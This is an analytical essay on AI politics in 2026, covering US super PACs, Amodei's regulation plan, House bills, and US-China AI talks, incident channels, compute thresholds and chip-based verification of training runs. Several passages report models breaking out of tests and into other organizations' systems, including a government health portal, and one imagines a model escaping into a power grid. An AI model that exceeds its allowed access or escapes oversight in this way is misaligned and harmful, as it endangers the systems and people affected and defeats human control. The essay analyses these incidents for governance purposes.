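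Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million, though it reported $34 million in cash on hand. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributes the super PACs' change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported then lost. Public First called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but Public First had itself taken part in the contest, and many Republicans who received no AI money also lost. Bores's defeat doesn't show that voters wanted weaker rules either, since primary voters in one New York district were choosing between several Democrats.

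### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Some of the strongest calls for limits on AI now come from within AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and on 30 November he published a plan for legislation.

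Amodei's plan would apply to the most advanced models. Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block its training or release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank examiners do. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. An agency would set capability thresholds that no model could cross without matching safeguards. Parekh considers this close to a licence to train AI. Amodei wants the federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed.

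Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He argued that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). As a hypothetical example, if compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would barely notice, but a start-up with revenue of $30 million would probably have to close. The large company might welcome the rules even if they made nobody safer. Sacks added that the rules could not work for the many small, customized models that businesses use.

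Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. This is a reason to regulate some small models, but it doesn't address the cost to start-ups. Amodei's thresholds offer a better answer. If the rules depend on what a model can do, a model that sorts invoices would never reach the thresholds. The effect on start-ups would depend largely on who sets the thresholds and whether they stay high enough to spare harmless products. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm, so his plan would add to Sacks's preferred remedy rather than replace it.

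Many people on the left share the suspicion of regulatory capture, but they want rules that somebody else writes, whereas Sacks would respond with fewer rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The pro-human coalition's principles likewise included one against companies having undue influence over their own rules. Amodei therefore faces opponents on both sides, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside his own company.

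Amodei's motives matter less than whether rivals would follow the same rules. He argues that only a law can ensure that every company complies. According to a New York Times essay by Jasmine Sun, quoted in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), some Anthropic employees asked whether the company should stop training better models even if OpenAI carried on, and Amodei rejected the idea. A player in an assurance game, who prefers to cooperate only if others do, would respond this way, but so might a company that wanted only to appear cautious. Delays that cost money are better evidence than statements. Amodei said Anthropic had put off training its next model for six weeks, and OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September.

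### Where the bills stand

Congress had passed none of this by early December 2026. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement since Amodei's first appeal.

Two bills in the House of Representatives address the most advanced AI. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, outlined a revised FRONTIER Act. It would set a national minimum for AI rules and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops a more powerful successor to itself, as a catastrophic risk. The same day, two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, announced the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Hashim and colleagues thought either bill might have a chance, but called the prospects for federal legislation within a few months "grim".

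Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January. Democrats will then control both houses, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI law. They will still need Republicans, because most bills require 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto whatever passes. The alliance of 2025 is a poor guide to their chances of passing a law, because it only had to remove a paragraph from a bill.

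States may act sooner. In November, a report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work on the recommendation with the legislature from January. Democrats dominate California's government, so they can pass such a law without a cross-party alliance.

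### The builders as the new outgroup

The coalition is angrier at the people who make AI than at AI itself. Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, called the pro-human movement "an immune response" to Silicon Valley. According to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), lawmakers had come to see AI executives as a "monumental political liability" by October. AI's makers are the kind of common enemy that Sherif warned against, because they are a group of people.

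The clearest example is the MisAnthropic Statement of November 2026, whose signatories accuse Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They include Nate Soares, who wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and an entrepreneur known online as "Beff Jezos", who wants to build AI as fast as possible. Both oppose Anthropic, but their views on AI are so different that a shared stance toward it can't be what brought them together.

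Uniting against a domestic enemy harms relations with China less than uniting against a foreign one, because people can distrust American AI companies without hating the Chinese. That distrust also weakens the argument that the companies must win a race on the country's behalf. But the distrust can be nationalist too. Bannon complained that Silicon Valley might not be loyal enough to the United States, and someone who agrees with him is unlikely to want Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

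Calling engineers traitors to their species is dangerous, because an unstable listener could attack someone. Miller may have meant a political struggle when he spoke of a holy war, but such a listener could take him literally. This language also alienates people the coalition needs. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful models are too dangerous to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. These employees can tell lawmakers what the unreleased models do and what an inspector should look for, but they may keep quiet if the people asking for their help also call them enemies of humanity.

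## Talks between governments on AI risk

Even the strictest American AI law would leave Chinese companies free to build whatever it forbade. The United States and China have therefore discussed AI risk, including at all three meetings between their presidents from May to November 2026. They agreed to hold regular talks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but set no limits on what either country's companies could build.

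### From Lima to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. There was no second round before Joe Biden left office, but he and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

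The promise was easy to make because neither government had said it wanted software to launch missiles, and neither could check whether people or software made the decisions inside the other's command posts. Still, two nuclear rivals had accepted the same rule about AI.

Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) cited China's foreign ministry as saying they had agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. That month the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also spoke of a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) took the hopeful view that the summit had made the two countries more pragmatic about AI. Four months later, Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing.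 Round two* (2026) pointed out that the two governments had signed nothing and that the American chips licensed for sale to China were still not reaching buyers there.

### Washington in September

On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes a round of trade consultations and adds in one sentence that the teams discussed AI.

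Xi then made a state visit to Washington and said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had just written on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. According to the same article, this was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

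Both governments published lists of what they had agreed. On AI, the lists contained a dialogue about risks and benefits, due to meet again in November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese list called it an AI dialogue (Wang, 2026, *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*).

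Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence," including systems that fall far short of the superintelligence Hinton fears. Once the channel is running, this could lead to disagreement over what it covers. If an ordinary chatbot gives a naval officer false information, a Chinese official might consider that an AI incident, while an American official might say the channel was meant for more advanced systems.

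### Shenzhen in November

The third meeting took place on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies, and lasted about an hour. The presidents had tariffs, farm exports, Iran and shipping to discuss as well as AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a short summary and a weak source, reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had also talked about superintelligence but did not define it. China's account repeated that AI should always be under human control. Yet the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published the same day, describes two leaders who still disagreed.

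The most specific claim came from Bessent, who said on American television the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also described the agreement in the same interview as covering "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first version of the rule, but probably not the second.

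Neither version appeared in any written statement released after the talks. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

| Meeting | What leaders or ministers said | What the governments wrote | What they had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should decide on nuclear use | The same, in both accounts | Nothing that outsiders can check |
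| Beijing, May 2026 | Bessent spoke of a protocol against terrorists | China announced talks between governments | Discussed AI during trade talks in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | Xi wanted human control, Trump wanted no new curbs | A dialogue and an incident channel, in both accounts | Still setting up the channel in mid-November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, Bessent described a military rule | Human control of AI, in China's account | Nothing announced by early December |

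The incident channel is the most concrete item in the table, but on the eve of the Shenzhen summit the governments had not said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). They also had not announced a separate date for the November dialogue.

### Chips and export controls

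The two governments were tightening controls on each other's AI industries in the same weeks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres outside China that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. Chinese companies had been renting computing power in such centres, which let them use advanced American chips without importing them. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

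China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but it still allows foreigners to use Chinese models through websites and apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the ministry finalizes the list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

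The leaders' concern about AI may be sincere despite these controls, because a government that thinks AI is dangerous has good reason to keep it from a rival. Bessent made this argument when he said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. But a state can restrict its rival's computing power without the rival's consent, so these controls are a form of self-protection rather than cooperation.

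Personal warmth made little difference. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader, and the two men hugged. According to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The chip rule took effect anyway. A friendship between two presidents also gives companies and armies little to rely on after either president leaves office. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington to strain the goodwill.

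### Fear, trade or crisis management

Some evidence suggests that shared fear helped produce the talks. Between July and September 2026, American companies disclosed several cases in which their models had broken into other organizations' systems, and Anthropic called for slower development. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) treats these events as the background to the Washington summit. They probably influenced an agreement, reached that same month, to report AI incidents.

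They can't explain the dialogue itself, though, because Trump and Xi had agreed to it in May. The talks also didn't look like an emergency response to a danger to humanity. Trade officials held the September round during trade consultations, and the summits also dealt with a truce in the tariff war and tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. The trade officials' role is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bessent is in charge of much of the administration's AI policy as well as its economic relations with China. But the presidents would probably have met three times even without any concern about AI.

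Each side has also attributed the other's interest in talks to rivalry, which leaves little room for a shared fear of AI. In June, Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth (2026), *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He added that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI only because the United States led, so it had to keep its lead. 观察者网 reported his remarks in Chinese and accused him in the headline of talking nonsense (*美财长大放厥词*, 2026). A month later, Chinese state media and commentators were saying that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead (Asia Times, 2026).

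These statements were partly for domestic audiences. A treasury secretary would sound weak if he told New York businessmen that he was negotiating with China out of fear, and so would a Chinese official who said the same about the United States in Beijing, so their public statements may understate how worried they are. By November, Bessent had changed his emphasis. In a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he spoke of shared risks, exchanging methods for testing models before release, and preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries.

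Even if neither government believes in runaway superintelligence, one could mistake an AI accident for an attack. If an American model escaped from a test and got into the computers that run a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States and have to decide within hours, or less, whether it was an accident or the start of an attack. Al-Sayed notes that civilian and military networks are so entangled that such an intrusion could reach systems for commanding nuclear weapons. A phone call might prevent a war, and both governments would want to be able to make it however much they distrusted each other. In September their militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, which suggests that they were concerned about misunderstandings more generally.

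Trade probably brought the presidents together, while the summer's AI incidents influenced what they agreed. The wish to manage crises explains the incident channel and the talk of human control over weapons better than fear of a machine takeover does.

There is even less sign that AI led the two sides to see themselves as one group. Xi's phrase "human control" could appeal to a common humanity, but the Washington list cited the Second World War alliance as something that had once united the countries. China's foreign minister then spoke of preventing a revival of militarism, in a year that marked 80 years since the trial of Japan's wartime leaders. In both cases, the common enemy was a group of people rather than AI.

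### Summits, the United Nations and scientists

Larger meetings have produced broader agreement but even fewer obligations. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". Later summits moved away from AI risk, and their names changed too. The Bletchley meeting was an AI Safety Summit, the 2025 meeting in Paris was an "Action" summit, and the 2026 meeting in New Delhi was an "Impact" summit. China signed the Paris summit's declaration, but the United States refused.

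The United Nations General Assembly has created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. The assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The same month, 35 of the 85 countries at a conference on military AI in Spain endorsed principles for its responsible use. Neither the United States nor China did, although their presidents had accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons. They may prefer to bargain with each other because other countries couldn't amend a two-country agreement.

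*America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), an article by Thomas Greminger, head of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), calls these efforts "mostly disjointed and reactive". Greminger is still hopeful, because he thinks a shared perception of threat may be enough to bring rivals into talks. The record since 2023 supports that view, but not the stronger claim that rivals will then agree to significant sacrifices.

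Scientists from the two countries have made more specific proposals than their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run unofficial talks on military AI since 2019. In a separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Geoffrey Hinton and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have met leading Chinese researchers such as Andrew Yao. At their March 2024 meeting in Beijing, they proposed several "red lines". One would forbid any AI system from copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help. Another would forbid systems from taking steps to gain power without permission.

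Red lines like these give diplomats a starting point, and scientists can discuss them without committing their governments. But the scientists also can't promise that anyone will obey them. Other experts have proposed measures suited to an agreement between two nuclear powers. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists putting nuclear systems off limits, keeping humans in control of serious cyberattacks and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

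The most detailed recent plan for governments is the Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, which the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, launched in July 2026. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) makes the case for it. The compact would cover four dangers: cyberattacks on vital systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control. Governments would have the most advanced models tested before release, and companies would report serious incidents within about 72 hours. The plan is designed to leave everything else to national governments, so countries could keep competing over chips and markets.

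The article argues for the compact and overstates how firm the existing agreement is, since its evidence includes voluntary frameworks, draft bills and laboratories' published policies as well as laws. But it shows that officials in very different political systems list similar dangers, which is the first of the steps from danger to agreement.

### Would any of this prevent a disaster?

Sceptics can point out that leaders have endorsed human control of AI for two years without changing what companies in their countries build. A declaration may even do harm if it makes the public think somebody has dealt with the problem.

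Defenders of small steps reply that states seldom begin with a comprehensive treaty. GCSP cites civil aviation and nuclear safety as systems that grew out of narrow, practical rules. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) likewise valued the Washington summit for its working groups, though it had produced no major breakthrough. The 1963 hotline is a fair precedent, since a test ban followed within weeks, but the United States and the Soviet Union had already been negotiating that ban for five years. Nobody is yet negotiating a limit on AI, so the AI safety channel has no comparable agreement to lead to.

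Unlike the Cold War version, the incident channel also depends on companies telling their governments what has happened. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up centres to notify each other of missile launches and other military matters. Each government owned its missiles, so it knew when it was about to launch one. Private companies own the most advanced AI, and Al-Sayed points out that some break-ins became known only because the companies reported them, sometimes months later. An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health portal in June 2026, and Australia, an American ally, did not hear of it until September. Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident it doesn't know about. Al-Sayed concludes that such a channel is pointless unless governments also regulate the companies. That goes a little too far, because either side could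 still use the line to ask about an intrusion it had noticed. But without a legal duty to report, the warnings would come much too late.

The compact's 72-hour rule wouldn't solve this. Three days is a reasonable time for a company to investigate a theft or a failed safeguard, but in the power grid example, the officials in Beijing might have to choose a response long before the three days were up.

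Another group of sceptics thinks that talk of rogue machines distracts people from the risk of war between the countries that use them. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, retells a CNN report about an incident that spring. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The American military began preparing to intercept the ship by force. Biddle contrasts the lack of interest in this case with the alarm about AI that might one day decide to kill everyone.

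Bessent's military rule would not have prevented this incident, because a human analyst asked for the report and human officers made the preparations. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, explain why a person's presence may not be enough. AI can flood leaders with information during a crisis, amplify their blind spots and speed up each side's reactions to the other. A commander with four minutes to decide and a confidently worded summary on the screen has only formal control. A more useful rule might require officers to confirm any AI-written claim with an independent source before they act on it.

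Biddle is less persuasive about the danger of losing control of AI. He complains that warnings of extinction are vague about how it would happen, and they often are. But models have already broken out of tests and into other organizations' computers without anyone asking them to, so loss of control isn't only hypothetical. The two concerns also share some remedies. A channel that let Beijing ask about a rogue program would also have let Washington ask about a ship. The conflict between them is mostly over attention, and it would become serious if governments believed that a sentence about human control had dealt with military AI.

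### What an agreement would have to define

People who agree that AI must stay under human control may still disagree about what that forbids. Penalties imposed after a catastrophe would come too late, so the limit has to apply to something that happens earlier and is easier to measure.

The most popular candidate for a shared threshold is the amount of computing used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations. South Korean rules and a Chinese technical standard both set the threshold for advanced systems at around 10²⁶ operations, according to GCSP, and a draft bill in the US Congress proposed a similar figure. The similarity is encouraging, but these thresholds decide which systems get closer scrutiny. A threshold that required companies to stop would meet far more resistance, even at the same number.

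The measure appeals to people who want to check compliance because the chips needed for a large training run are hard to hide. As a rough calculation, suppose an advanced chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A company could finish it in a little over three months with 30,000 chips, which fill a large building and use as much electricity as a small town.

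A fixed limit on computing for training would become less effective as methods improved. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a company could train an equally capable model with a ninth as much. It would need about 3,300 chips for the same three months, well below the threshold. Governments would have to lower the limit as methods improved and renegotiate it each time. A limit on training also wouldn't stop companies from making a finished model more dangerous by giving it better tools or letting it run for longer.

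### Counting chips and checking training

Inspectors would have to answer two questions: where the chips are, and what they are doing.

Checking known data centres for forbidden training runs may be relatively easy. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The company would keep a full log of the training run, and inspectors would rerun small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. They would need to examine only a small sample of the chips. If a forbidden run used 30,000 of a centre's 100,000 chips, inspectors who picked ten at random would have about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one that had taken part. If the run used only 1,000 chips, they would have to pick about 300 to have a 95 percent chance.

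The inspectors could do the rerun on a sealed computer inside the building, so the model would never leave. No pair of rival states has tried this. Both governments would still have to trust the sealed computer and the recording device in the chip, and engineers would have to show that no one could fool either device.

Secret data centres are a harder problem. If a country has a million advanced chips, 30,000 is only 3 percent of them. Accounting for 95 percent of the chips would be a good result in most audits, but the missing 50,000 would still be enough for a forbidden run. Inspectors would therefore need records of every sale, breakdown and resale, starting at the factories.

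The rivalry both helps and hinders inspection. The American rule on remote access gives data centres a reason to find out who is renting their chips and how much computing those customers use, which inspectors would also want to know. But export controls encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced American chip they could buy under licence, because they were building up their own supply. He thought they were many years behind. As they catch up, American officials will learn less about China's computing power from American sales records, and an agreement will depend more on access to Chinese factories.

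### Something for each side

Both governments would also have to believe that an agreement leaves them better off than having none. Keeping powerful models away from terrorists easily meets this condition, because neither government wants a private group to be able to make a new pathogen, and neither gives the other an advantage by preventing it. Warning each other about accidents meets it too. Bessent and the Chinese government have sounded most alike on these two subjects.

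A joint limit on the most advanced AI systems is much harder to agree on, because it restricts what the United States and China are competing for. If both stopped now, the United States would keep whatever lead it has, so China would probably ask for something in return. Access to American chips is the obvious offer, since Beijing has long objected to the export controls. But the United States couldn't take chips back once they were installed in Chinese data centres, while China could quickly expel the inspectors checking the limit. The two sides would have to trade chips for inspections in small steps, so that neither could gain much by quitting partway through.

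That offer may also be losing value. If Chinese companies already prefer to wait for domestic chips, permission to buy second-best American ones won't persuade Beijing to admit foreign inspectors. Washington could offer its best chips instead, but Trump has refused to sell those. Washington could also offer to accept the same inspections in American data centres, which would apply the limit equally to both countries without giving China more chips. American companies would object, and Bessent's argument is a reason against it too. He believes China talks about AI because the United States is ahead, so in his view any limit that let China catch up would remove its reason to keep talking.
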